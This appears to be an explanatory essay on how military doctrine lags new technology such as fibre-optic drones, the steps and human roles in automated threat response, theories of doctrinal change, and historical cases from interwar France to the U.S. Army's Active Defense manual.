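# Military doctrine under rapid technological change, and the risks of automated threat detection and response

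## What doctrine is, and how a threat is detected and answered

Military doctrine is the officially approved set of principles and methods by which a military uses its forces. Staff officers write it into manuals, schools teach it, and units train by it. Automated threat detection and response is the use of machines to detect an attack and, in some systems, to act against it without a human deciding on each action. Because doctrine grows out of experience, it tends to lag behind new weapons. If it lags too far, and if people keep failing to detect or answer attacks in time, armed forces have a reason to let machines respond for them. The machines may then act faster than anyone can judge whether they are right.

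Fibre-optic drones show how new technology puts pressure on doctrine. Operators control most small drones by radio. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, therefore treats a drone's radio and satellite-navigation links as weak points, which a defender can disrupt or trace back to the operator. In Ukraine, both sides now also fly drones that carry a spool of hair-thin glass fibre for pictures and commands, which leaves no radio control signal to jam. *Fiber Optic Drones* (Braszko, 2025), written for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, explains that these drones can escape many defensive systems that search for radio emissions. In March 2025, while the 2023 manual was still current, Lieutenant General Joseph Ryan discussed in the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* how far the U.S. Army lagged other militaries in adjusting to them.

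The defender is left with only a late warning. The manual taught soldiers to watch the sky, and Braszko advises them to listen, since the spool makes the drone heavier and louder. But a small drone at 45 miles an hour covers 20 metres a second, so a sentry who first hears it at 300 metres has 15 seconds. That gives an officer very little time to take a report, rule out a friendly aircraft and give an order, though it is ample time for a camera, a computer and a gun wired together. A commander may have to decide, before any manual covers the question, whether to let the gun fire by itself.

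### Doctrine and its neighbours

The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) defines doctrine as fundamental principles, together with the tactics, techniques, procedures, terms and symbols that support them. Doctrine is "authoritative but requires judgment in application", and it covers how forces fight with what they have now. A proposal for fighting differently in five to fifteen years is called a *concept*, and units do not operate by it.

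People often confuse doctrine with policy, plans and rules of engagement, which are separate things. Policy sets out what a government or ministry permits and requires, as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does for autonomy in weapons. A plan commits particular forces to a particular task. Rules of engagement are orders on when and against whom troops may use force.

Doctrine overlaps with tactics, which are the arrangement of forces in relation to each other, the ground and the enemy. A platoon that hangs nets over its trench changes its tactics immediately, but the change becomes doctrine only when the Army approves and publishes it. Until then, the Primer refuses to call a local best practice even a "technique". Changes that troops make from experience, often ahead of any manual, are called *adaptation*, and they are why an army with outdated manuals may still fight well. The Primer quotes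 the historian Michael Howard, who was tempted to declare that whatever doctrine the armed forces were working on, they had it wrong. Howard thought their capacity to get it right quickly when the moment came was what mattered.

Doctrine also has levels, which should become outdated at different rates. The Army puts its fundamental principles in doctrine publications, how units conduct operations in field manuals, and specific methods in techniques publications. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), which introduced a 300-day revision process, ranks the doctrine common to all the services as capstone, keystone and core publications. A principle such as giving every operation a clear objective can stay useful through several generations of weapons, while a technique for finding a drone by its radio signal may be obsolete within one. The Army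 therefore intends to revise its doctrine publications rarely and its techniques publications often.

Publication dates don't fit that intention well in at least one case. The Army's capstone manual went through 22 editions between 1905 and 2019, about one every five years. The counter-drone manual, a techniques publication at the bottom of the hierarchy, went six years and four months between its April 2017 and August 2023 editions. The next edition came out in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* (2025), and by March 2026 the Army was revising it again. After a major change is published, the force takes one to three years to understand it, and the change can take up to five years to reach everybody, according to the Primer.

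While doctrine is being updated, guidance reaches troops by other routes. The Joint Staff can issue a "joint doctrine note", a stopgap without the authority of doctrine. In 2026 the Pentagon's task force on drone defence published a quick reference guide that includes a warning that it is no substitute for doctrine (quoted in Task & Purpose, 2026). Doctrinal lag is the time between a capability mattering in the field and approved doctrine reflecting it. A late manual is good evidence of this lag, but much weaker evidence that soldiers do not know what they are facing.

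### From sensor to response

A response to an attack has six steps, whether people or machines carry them out. *Sensing* is detecting an object, with instruments or by ear. Radar gives range, direction and speed, cameras confirm by sight or heat, microphones pick up motors, and receivers catch radio signals. No single method is enough, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026), an account of a Pentagon handbook on drone defence. *Tracking* joins successive detections into a path, from which a computer can work out where the object is heading and when it will arrive. *Identifying* is determining whether the object is hostile, friendly or neither.

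*Deciding* means choosing whether and how to respond within the rules of engagement. *Acting* may mean jamming the control link, feeding the drone false navigation signals, shooting it down, or sounding an alarm so that people take cover. *Assessing* means finding out whether the action worked and whether another threat is coming. Depending on the result, the defender returns to an earlier step or ends the alert.

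Each step in detecting and answering a threat can fail on its own, and faster decisions do not fix a failure to sense or identify the threat. In December 2023, unidentified drones flew over restricted airspace at Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia, on and off for 17 days. Observers could see the drones, but officials could not establish whose they were or why they were there, and the Air Force moved its F-22 fighters elsewhere. A month later, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. Early accounts said the defenders had mistaken it for a returning American drone, which would have been a failure of identification. *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, describes the military's first assessment, which was that the drone had probably flown too low to be detected. The outpost had jammers but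 nothing that could shoot a drone down, so even prompt detection might not have stopped the attack.

The time a person has to decide is whatever remains after the other steps. Suppose a radar detects a propeller drone five kilometres away, flying at 140 miles an hour, the top speed that the Pentagon handbook gives for the class that includes Iran's Shahed-136. The drone will arrive in 80 seconds. If tracking and identification take 10 seconds and an interceptor needs 20 to reach the target, a person has 50 seconds to decide. If the drone flew twice as fast, it would arrive in 40 seconds. The other steps would still take 30, so the time to decide would fall by four-fifths, to 10 seconds.

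### In, on and out of the loop

Sensing and tracking mostly run without human approval, and the dispute is over identifying, deciding and acting. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until that person approves, *on the loop* if the system will act unless that person vetoes it, and *out of the loop* if the person has neither role. One battery can mix these arrangements. For example, software may label each track as hostile or harmless while an officer approves every launch. The officer is then in the loop for the decision to fire but out of it for the identification on which that decision rests. The officer may also accept the label without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. Assessment matters too, because a system that judges its first shot a miss and fires again has made a second decision.

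The Pentagon's terms draw roughly the same distinctions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that officials and commentators routinely conflate the terms. The definitions may also change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026).

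There is also confusion about what the rules require. Colonel Marc Pelini, then an official in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said in 2021 that department policy required a human in the loop, although defeating a swarm might one day take faster decisions than one person can make (ASDNews, *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*, 2021). The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls that requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* supports Horowitz, because it requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard than a human in the loop. Pelini may have been thinking of the rules of engagement for counter-drone units, which can be stricter than policy.

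The distinction between being on the loop and being out of it is less clear than it sounds. An operator on the loop can veto an engagement, but one with 10 seconds and several drones on the screen hardly has time to do so. People who are out of the loop for a given shot have usually shaped it beforehand. According to a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, existing automated air defences complete engagements by themselves only within a narrow envelope and to parameters that a person has set in advance.

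### False alarms and misses

A detector can report an attack that is not there, which is a *false alarm*, or fail to report a real one, which is a *miss*. Both errors happen because some birds and drones look alike on radar. The system scores each object by how threatening it appears, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm.

A radar might pick up 1,000 objects in a night, ten of them attacking drones. At a strict setting, the system might flag seven of the drones and 1 per cent of the other objects, giving three misses and about ten false alarms. At a looser setting, it might flag nine of the drones and 5 per cent of the other objects, giving one miss and about fifty false alarms. These figures are invented, but the trade-off is general. With a given sensor, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A better sensor can reduce both. Adding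 a second sensor of the same quality still leaves a trade-off, because requiring both to agree misses more attacks, while letting either trigger the alarm produces more false alarms. When attacks are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. If only one of the 1,000 objects were an attacking drone, even the strict setting would give about ten false alarms and at most one true one.

The defences at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait missed an Iranian drone attack on 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Alarms had been sending soldiers to their bunkers since the previous evening. At about 9.38 in the morning loudspeakers announced an "all clear", and some 20 minutes later the drone came through the roof of the command post and killed six soldiers. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that Army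 investigators found that neither radar nor any other defensive measure had detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded. The drone's jet engine made it faster than the type American troops usually met, and it dived vertically, according to Hindustan Times' *US sensors failed to detect jet-powered Iranian drone that killed 6 servicemen*.

KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* reports that soldiers heard a strange sound for about ten seconds before the impact. In principle, an automatic gun linked to microphones might have used those seconds to respond. But one soldier told investigators that the port had no air defences at all, in which case automating the decision to fire would not have helped. The Army maintains that every American base in Kuwait had layered defences.

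### Interception and retaliation

*Automated interception* is an automated response limited to stopping the incoming threat, such as shooting down a missile. *Automated retaliation* is an automated response that strikes back at the supposed attacker. Much of the disagreement about automated response arises because people use examples of one to argue about the other.

To intercept an object, a defender only has to determine whether it is about to hit something that must be protected. To retaliate, the defender has to know who sent it, and the Army's counter-drone manual warns that adversaries exploit the difficulty of attributing drone attacks. An interceptor that leaves late is useless, whereas a counterstrike can usually wait for evidence. The exception is when the attack would destroy the means of striking back, which is the reasoning behind launching nuclear missiles on warning. A mistaken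 interception wastes ammunition or, at worst, brings down an airliner or a friendly aircraft, but the system has still fired only at the object it detected. Mistaken retaliation starts an attack on people who had done nothing, and they may strike back.

American policy has long treated interception as a separate case. The version of Directive 3000.09 in force until 2023 allowed the Department of Defense to use human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle alone, provided the weapons did not select people as targets. Interception can still be hard to distinguish from retaliation. A defender who traces a drone's control signal can fire on its operator. If a system bought for defence did this unprompted, it would be retaliating on a small scale.

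### The argument in three links

The argument that joins these subjects makes three claims, and each could be false even if the others are true. The first is that doctrine lags behind technology. When Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026, he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. His statement is weak evidence because he was promoting a reorganisation. Theories of military change, histories of earlier periods of rapid invention, and the publication records of manuals are better evidence. They also have to show that the lag does harm, because some of it is deliberate. Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine office, says in the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating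 drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* (2026) that the past year's work went mostly into fielding drones and learning to use them, and that growing expertise will help settle what doctrine should contain.

Evidence on whether lag and human failure tempt states to automate their response comes from investigations of missed attacks, the reasons officials give for automation, and the systems they buy and deploy. The investigations need careful reading, because a faster response would not fix some failures of people and institutions. Before the attack on Tower 22, the responsible command had turned down a request for more air defences, and survivors of the attack at Port Shuaiba say their own request failed for lack of resources.

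The last claim is that automated response dangerously outpaces human judgement. The *War on the Rocks* essay calculates that a thousand strikes in a day, the tempo many accounts give for the war with Iran, leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This assumes that one team makes all the decisions in sequence; ten teams working in parallel would have over 14 minutes for each decision. Firmer evidence has to come from models of how such systems interact, accident reports from air defence, the record of false nuclear warnings, experiments and wargames, and armed forces' current use of these systems and the rules that govern it.

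## Theories of how armed forces change their doctrine

Most political scientists who study doctrine try to explain why armies change it at all. Large organisations resist change because they run on routines that took years to build, and armies would be expected to resist it more than most. Yet Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, reports that the U.S. Army changed its doctrine five times between 1945 and 2001, only once during a war. Gallo thinks three of the five changes altered how the Army meant to fight, while the other two changed principles more than practice.

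The theories differ on what starts a change in doctrine, and therefore on how long doctrine will lag behind technology and who could shorten the lag. To compare them, suppose an army's doctrine requires commanders to mass their armoured vehicles before an attack. Then a $2,000 drone appears that can find any such gathering and direct artillery onto it. The army could hide its vehicles better, buy its own drones, spread the vehicles out, or give up the massed attack.

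### Ministers and generals

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen argued that the cause of doctrinal change lies outside the army. He compared theories of organisations with theories of the balance of power, using Britain, France and Germany between the world wars as cases. In his account, generals left alone keep their existing doctrine because they dislike uncertainty and a new doctrine brings plenty of it. Civilian leaders step in when a rival grows stronger or defeat looks likelier. They lack military expertise, so they work through a "maverick", an officer willing to break with colleagues. Change is therefore slow when nobody in government is worried, as in a long peace, and fast in a crisis.

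In the drone example, a defence minister who fears invasion sees film of burning tank columns, finds a colonel who has argued for dispersal, and puts the colonel in charge of the new manual. If the minister did not fear invasion, the army would keep the old manual.

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen argued that peacetime innovation starts within the service, when respected senior officers notice a lasting change in the security environment and develop a new "theory of victory", an account of what the next war will look like and how to win it. They must then create a path to high rank for younger officers who practise the new way of fighting. Civilians can speed this up, but they do not control the promotions that decide who commands later. Change therefore takes about a generation. A lieutenant who joined a new drone branch today might become a general around 2050. Gallo points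 out that two of Rosen's three peacetime cases, the U.S. Navy's move to aircraft carriers and the Marine Corps' move to amphibious assault, took more than two decades.

Rosen treated wartime change as a different problem. An army at war has plenty of experience to learn from, but it first has to work out what to measure. British commanders in the First World War grasped the value of the tank only once they judged success by how much manpower it used up. Armies tend to learn such lessons late, when there may be little of the war left to influence.

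### Culture and cost

Armies under similar pressure often choose different doctrines. In *Imagining War*, Elizabeth Kier (1999) attributes this to culture, meaning the assumptions that officers share about soldiers and war. She argues that culture shapes how an army responds to limits set by civilians. When French politicians shortened conscription between the wars, French officers believed that short-service conscripts could not manage complex attacks, so they adopted a defensive doctrine. Culture might also lead armies to draw different lessons from the same film of burning armoured columns. An army that regards the armoured charge as its purpose might blame poor camouflage, while one with a tradition of dispersed infantry might take the film as confirmation of its existing doctrine.

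Culture usually slows change, and Kier's theory does not predict when change will happen. Her cases concern choices made in peacetime, but later writers have described how war can disrupt a culture. According to Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff, a military's culture can change when senior leaders reshape it, when an external shock forces it to change, or when one army imitates another. Culture may also affect who understands a new weapon first. In *Military Innovation Studies*, a survey of the field, Griffin (2017) describes Dima Adamsky's finding that the United States led in military information technology, but the Soviet Union, which was least able to keep up, was the first to recognise that this technology changed the character of war.

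Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory explains more about the speed of change. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that to adopt an innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. An innovation that is cheap and fits existing units should spread quickly. An expensive one stays with rich states, and one that requires deep reorganisation favours flexible forces over rigid ones. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a state that cannot adopt an innovation may try to counter it or look for allies.

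In this theory, how quickly an army adopts a drone depends on how much it must reorganise to use it. Almost any army can afford to buy some drones and attach them to its tank battalions, perhaps within months. Giving up the massed attack could take many years, because it would change whom the army recruits, how it trains and which officers matter. War has only an indirect effect in the theory, because it loosens budgets but money alone cannot reorganise an army.

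*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016) disputes that drones are easy to acquire. It argues that advanced weapons require laboratories, test facilities and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries, and that armed forces also need the organisation and infrastructure to use them. The study covered loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and dive onto it), reconnaissance drones and combat drones, so its argument may apply less to drones assembled from commercial parts.

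### Change from below

In 2006 Adam Grissom surveyed this literature and divided it into four schools. Posen's work belongs to the school on civil-military relations, Rosen's to the one on rivalry within a service, and Kier's to the one on culture. The fourth school covers rivalry between services. After the Second World War, for example, the U.S. Air Force concentrated on long-range bombers, and the Army saw the helicopter mainly as a means of supply, scouting and evacuation. The Marine Corps, whose survival was in question, saw an opportunity. According to Gallo, its schools issued a tentative manual on helicopter operations in 1947, four years before Marines flew the first airmobile operation in Korea. In the drone example, an army might change quickly if it feared that the air force would otherwise take over the drones and their budget.

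Grissom noticed that all four schools explained change from the top down, and he called for research on changes that troops make themselves. Griffin recounts that researchers with access to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan produced a great deal of it. Change from below starts when a unit finds a solution to a problem it has run into, which may take days. It mostly happens in war, because troops in peacetime have no enemy to expose their mistakes.

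Changes that begin in the field are slow to reach the wider institution. Nina Kollars studied the gun trucks that American soldiers improvised in the field and found that informal networks solved the immediate problem without necessarily producing lasting innovation. Sergio Catignani's work on the British army in Afghanistan suggests that excellent adaptation by lower-level units can even reduce the pressure on senior levels to learn. In the drone example, crews might start hanging nets and parking their vehicles apart within a week. If that kept most of them alive, the staff college could go on teaching the massed attack.

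Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied learning in organisations, distinguished *single-loop learning*, which corrects errors within an existing framework, from *double-loop learning*, which questions the framework. For example, an army uses single-loop learning when it improves the camouflage of its massed vehicles, and double-loop learning when it asks whether to mass them at all. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, calls armed forces "archetypal single-loop learners" because they adapt well within their doctrine but resist revising its core (Ryan, in *The military learning deficit in the West*). War probably favours single-loop learning, since it exposes errors quickly and leaves little time to reconsider first principles.

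Argyris and Schön thought organisations needed both kinds of learning. An army that reconsidered its whole doctrine every time it lost a vehicle could not train anyone. It would be a mistake to treat one kind as good and the other as bad, as Griffin says writers on the military often do.

### Where the predictions diverge

| Theory | Who acts first on the drone | When the army gives up massing | What would count against the theory |
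|---|---|---|---|
| Posen | Ministers | Soon after a threat alarms them | Generals rewrite doctrine without civilian pressure |
| Rosen | Senior officers | After about a generation | A deep change lasts without new careers to support it |
| Kier | Officers whose beliefs the drone confirms | When the army's culture allows it | Armies with different cultures respond alike |
| Horowitz | States with money and flexible forces | Long after buying drones | Rigid forces reorganise as fast as flexible ones |
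| Change from below | Vehicle crews | In practice within weeks, in the manual perhaps never | Crews under fire keep massing until someone orders them to stop |

An army at peace that watches drones destroy another country's tanks is a better test of these theories than an army at war, because nearly all of them predict that an army at war will change something. Posen's theory predicts that the peacetime army won't change if its government feels safe. Under Rosen's theory, it can change if a respected general takes up the cause, though the results will come decades later. Horowitz's theory predicts that it will buy drones and keep its tank brigades.

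Ryan sees energetic learning in individual Western units since 2022, but little in the institutions above them. This fits the work on change from below, except that these units were learning from a foreign war, without an enemy of their own. The U.S. Senate's defence bill for 2025 also required the armed forces to report regularly on what they had learned from Ukraine. This looks like a mild form of the civilian pressure Posen describes, although an army can report what it has learned without changing its doctrine.

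### Which theories could be wrong

Posen's theory is easy to refute if it means that doctrine changes only when civilians intervene. Gallo finds that intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient in the American cases. The Army revised its doctrine repeatedly without it, and President Kennedy's push for a doctrine of counterinsurgency (fighting guerrillas) failed. Posen has since argued that armed forces also write doctrine to head off civilian intervention. That is plausible, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because a change made without intervention can now be explained as an attempt to prevent it.

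Rosen's theory is similarly hard to disprove. He counts a change as a major innovation only if it alters how a main combat arm fights or creates a new one, and he excludes new manuals that leave an army's workings as they were. This rule is sensible because armies do relabel old habits, but defenders of the theory can also use it to dismiss almost any quick change as superficial. The Army adopted a new doctrine in 1976 and replaced it with AirLand Battle in 1982. Gallo treats both as fundamental changes, and six years is much less than a generation.

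Ukraine is harder to reconcile with Rosen's theory. In February 2024, about two years into the full-scale invasion, it made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces. Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) that this meets Rosen's own definition of innovation, and that Rosen had described the limits on how fast armies could change before digital technology. By contrast, Matthew Revels and Eric Uribe, two U.S. Army officers, argue in Small Wars Journal's *The Innovation Imperative* (2025) that Ukraine adapts quickly but fails to standardise what it learns, and that some formations still use outdated ideas.

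Both accounts can be true, since a country can create a drone branch while its other brigades fight much as before. The Ukrainian case seems to refute the claim that a new combat arm needs decades, or peace, to develop. It is weaker evidence against Rosen's mechanism, because a separate branch has its own command positions to which drone officers can be promoted.

Kier's theory is most at risk of explaining everything after the fact. If a researcher infers an army's culture from its doctrine, the culture will always match the doctrine. A fair test would have to establish what officers believed before they faced the choice of doctrine, and show that circumstances alone did not justify the belief. Douglas Porch thinks Kier's French case fails on the second point, because conscripts with less training may really have been less capable of attacking. In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France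 in 1940*, he also blames the defeat on poor execution of the doctrine rather than on the doctrine itself. Griffin adds that Kier, like most of the cultural school, claims that culture has an independent causal effect and then qualifies the claim.

Horowitz's theory is probably the easiest to test, because a researcher can estimate an innovation's cost and the reorganisation it requires before seeing who adopts it. An organisation's flexibility is harder to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to predict which would take up suicide bombing, reasoning that older groups are more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF object that using age conflicts with the management research behind the theory, and they propose size instead. If the result depends on which measure is chosen, it is only weak evidence for the theory.

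Research on change from below has a more basic problem. Revels and Uribe argue that an early study often cited for it never offered a theory of how armies adopt innovations. It is also hard to predict which units will adapt. The Pentagon tracks personnel, equipment and training, but the scholar Nora Bensahel told Army Times that these indicators do not measure adaptability.

Gallo suggests combining the theories, so that a threat starts the change and rivalry and culture then shape it. This is probably closer to the truth than any single cause, but it is harder to refute, because a change that one factor cannot explain can be credited to another. Griffin regrets that the four schools rarely compete. The drone example shows why this matters, because a theory in which ministers, generals and culture can each set the pace cannot predict when the army will disperse its tanks.

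### Years and weeks

Ryan estimates that unit tactics in Ukraine change every one to two weeks. At that rate, tactics would change 21 to 43 times during the American Joint Staff's 300-day process for revising a manual. Theories that explain doctrinal change through military careers or national threats cannot predict these week-to-week changes in tactics.

Theories of slow change can still help explain which armies can change in weeks. Whether an officer has a reason to support a crew's idea, for example, depends on how the army promotes people. The historian Williamson Murray, whom Griffin quotes, argued that the culture an army forms in peacetime determines how well it adapts in war. These theories therefore apply best to the upper levels of doctrine and the organisation around it, and hardly at all to techniques. An army can also make many quick corrections without changing its framework,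 such as when it repeatedly improves its camouflage but keeps the massed attack in its manual.

Matthew Tattar of the U.S. Naval War College argues that armed forces copy and counter new technology so fast that the advantage of having it first soon disappears, as The Signal (2025) reports. If he is right, an army that gets a new drone a few months late may lose little. His argument is less reassuring for an army that keeps massing its vehicles for years after such drones have become common, because that army has neither copied the innovation nor countered it.

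If Horowitz's theory is right, armies will tend to buy automatic anti-drone guns before they disperse their armoured forces, because fitting a gun to an existing vehicle costs money but requires little reorganisation, while dispersal requires a great deal. They may then have the guns in service well before they have settled how crews should supervise them.

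## Histories of doctrine made under rapid change

Armies have often put new weapons into service before agreeing how to use them. Historians often return to four such episodes: the French and German armies between the world wars, the U.S. Army's "Pentomic" division of the late 1950s, its Active Defense manual of 1976, and American nuclear strategy after 1945. Three of the new doctrines took only about three years to produce, and all three now have a poor reputation, which suggests that lag is not the main danger in doctrine.

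### France and Germany, 1921 to 1940

Doughty, in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, counts roughly 2,400 tanks on each side of the western front in May 1940, but only the Germans massed theirs. Since the two armies had much the same machines, historians have usually attributed the French defeat to doctrine.

The French had written their doctrine early, less than three years after the armistice. Philippe Pétain, who had led the French armies from 1917, put the lessons of the trenches into the Ministère de la guerre's *Instruction provisoire du 6 octobre 1921 sur l'emploi tactique des grandes unités* (1930), a provisional instruction on handling large formations. Under this "methodical" doctrine, senior commanders kept close control of the fighting. Defenders held a continuous front and sealed off any breach before they counterattacked. In the attack, artillery conquered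 the ground and infantry then occupied it, advancing in short bounds.

The French high command was cautious partly because it doubted its own reservists, as *Au contact* (Passmore, 2026) describes. In 1925, five of eight senior corps commanders thought reserve sergeants and corporals incapable of leading even the small combat groups that Pétain's manuals allowed. In 1929 France cut military service to one year, which made close control seem even more necessary. Maxime Weygand, who succeeded Pétain in 1931, consulted senior officers and found that many disliked the rigidity of the existing instruction, but his attempt to revise it failed. Maurice Gamelin completed a revision in 1936, some 15 years after the provisional version, when new anti-tank guns, mortars and faster tanks had made it hard to postpone. The new instruction gave subordinates more room for initiative but kept much of the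 methodical battle.

The German army had issued its own new regulations, the *Truppenführung* ("troop leadership"), in 1933 and 1934, so the two manuals were only two or three years apart. The German regulations encouraged soldiers to use their initiative within the mission. They did not provide for the independent armoured divisions that later made the German army famous, and they did not describe the campaign of 1940 either.

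The armies differed more in their equipment and organisation than in their manuals. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, France spent 0.15 per cent of its army's budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939, because field telephones and couriers were good enough for a slow-moving battle. An army equipped this way could not have fought faster just by issuing a new manual. According to the Armée de Terre, today's French army, Gamelin accepted armoured divisions in principle only in September 1936, three years and eight months before the Germans attacked.

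The French had a chance to test their tactics on the Franco-German frontier between September 1939 and 9 May 1940, in a limited offensive and then in months of patrol clashes. Passmore estimates that at least 1,385 men died in action there. During the months of patrol clashes, the army partly dropped its objection to elite units and gave small groups more latitude, so its practice was changing faster than its manuals. German assault infantry then broke through elsewhere on the front, along the river Meuse, and opened the way for the tanks to reach the Channel.

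Franc, in *L'évolution de la doctrine*, blames the French defeat on the plan rather than the doctrine. The 1936 instruction called for an initial defence on a continuous front, with strong reserves, including armour, held close behind it for counterattacks. Gamelin instead sent his forces some 200 kilometres forward to meet the Germans, which used up his reserves at the start and left none to repair the front at Sedan. Franc is probably right that the plan departed from the manual, but this does not show that the doctrine was sound, because French infantry also lost at Sedan in the kind of defensive fight that the methodical doctrine was supposed to prepare them for. Passmore warns, however, that historians who judge French tactics only by the fighting on the Meuse are generalising from a very unequal contest.

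British officers formed armoured brigades made up almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with hardly any help from infantry or artillery. The Germans were more conservative and motorised the combined-arms tactics they had developed by 1918. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, compares the two armies in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942, where the British performed poorly despite their bolder reforms. In *Dangerous Changes*, the published version of the argument, Kuo holds that innovation is most likely to do harm when a state has taken on more commitments than it has the resources to meet. The state then strips its existing forces to fund a new capability before it has good evidence that the new one works.

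### The Pentomic division, 1956 to 1961

By the early 1950s American engineers could make atomic weapons for use on a battlefield, and any large body of troops had become a target for one. President Eisenhower's defence policy of October 1953 favoured the forces that could deliver nuclear weapons over long distances, and the U.S. Army was losing money and soldiers. *The Pentomic Era* (Bacevich, 1986) shows that the Army's leaders redesigned it both to survive nuclear attack and to withstand the budget cuts. The main reformers were the successive chiefs of staff Matthew Ridgway and Maxwell Taylor, along with James Gavin, who ran research and development. The 101st Airborne Division converted to the new design in the autumn of 1956.

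Gavin wanted units small enough that the Army could withstand losing one to a single nuclear blast. The resulting division had five "battle groups", each with five companies of five platoons. The airborne version shrank from more than 17,000 soldiers to 11,486. To attack, the division would blow a hole in the enemy's line with nuclear weapons and send columns racing through it. To defend, it would place its battle groups on separate "islands" three to five miles apart. Officers hoped to watch the gaps with future surveillance equipment and bring in supplies by aircraft, although the airborne division had only 37 helicopters. Colonel Henry Kelly complained at the time that Army doctrine offered "a verbal solution" to every difficult practical problem.

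In 1955 the Army staged the new kind of attack in the Nevada desert, in an exercise called Desert Rock VI. An armoured task force waited 3,000 metres from a 30-kiloton atomic device and was advancing eight minutes after the explosion, which impressed the reporters. But the Army had postponed the shot three times to get the right weather and spent days positioning the vehicles. The crews had taped over their sights and turned their turrets to the rear, so they could not see, move or shoot for half an hour before the blast. When the leading tanks came within 890 metres of the blast point, radiation inside them reached 10 roentgens an hour and the commander turned them away from the objective. More than 100 wheeled vehicles that the force relied on for supplies, repairs and medical evacuation took no part. The Army's classified report called the exercise "an unrealistic maneuver". The report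 on a later exercise admitted that the planners had put showing the Army at its best ahead of testing anything.

The equipment also arrived late. In fiscal year 1957, the Army devoted more than 43 per cent of its research and development effort to missiles and nuclear weapons, and 4.5 per cent to new vehicles. At the end of the decade it still had not fully fielded the armoured carrier that infantry supposedly needed to survive on a nuclear battlefield.

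The division was hard to command in the field because the reformers had removed a layer of headquarters, leaving the division commander to deal directly with as many as 16 units. The battle groups were poorly suited to conventional fighting, and commanders took men from combat units to keep supplies moving. General Arthur Collins remembered a map exercise in which the planners set off a 500-kiloton weapon somewhere between Stuttgart and Munich and dismissed his question about the damage.

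Most officers avoided openly criticising the Pentomic division while its architects were still serving, but were blunt years later. General Paul Freeman said, "Thank God we never had to go to war with it." RAND's *The U.S. Army Division in the Twentieth Century* dates the Pentomic era to 1956–60, and Bacevich describes the Army hurriedly dropping the concept after John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961. Because the division never fought, the case against it rests on exercises and on the memories of men who by then had nothing to lose by criticising it. Their verdict is probably fair, because they agree widely and describe specific practical faults.

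### Active Defense and AirLand Battle, 1973 to 1986

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the war destroyed equipment at a rate that alarmed American officers. The U.S. Army was just leaving Vietnam and faced a larger Soviet-led force in Germany. That summer the Army had set up its Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) under General William DePuy, who wanted a manual on how to win the first battle of a war while outnumbered, according to TRADOC's *Active Defense gives way to AirLand Battle* (2023).

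*Deciding What Has to Be Done* (Herbert, 1988) shows that DePuy also meant the manual to justify the Army's spending on new weapons. Major General John Cushman, whose staff at Fort Leavenworth would normally have written it, produced a draft, but DePuy rejected it as too abstract and moved the work to his own headquarters. On 18 and 19 November 1975 he and two other generals, Donn Starry and Paul Gorman, rewrote the six central chapters themselves. The Army approved the manual on 1 July 1976, two years and nine months after the war that had prompted it.

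Under the doctrine, called Active Defense, a covering force would meet the Soviet attack and locate its main effort. Commanders would then move battalions sideways from quieter sectors to concentrate against it. These battalions would fire from prepared positions and counterattack only with caution.

Starry's staff tested his ideas in a tabletop war game set near Hünfeld, a small town near the East German border. In one published result, the American force lost 83 combat vehicles and destroyed 297, or about 3.6 for each one lost. Lieutenant Colonel David Tamminen, who had designed the game, took this as proof that the defence would work. Yet the same article warned that an army outnumbered five to one had to destroy more than three or four enemy tanks for each one it lost. Tamminen also assumed that well-handled defenders would give the attackers no chance to shoot back. A covering force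 does not have to win the whole battle, so the result does not refute Active Defense, but it is weak evidence for an army's central doctrine.

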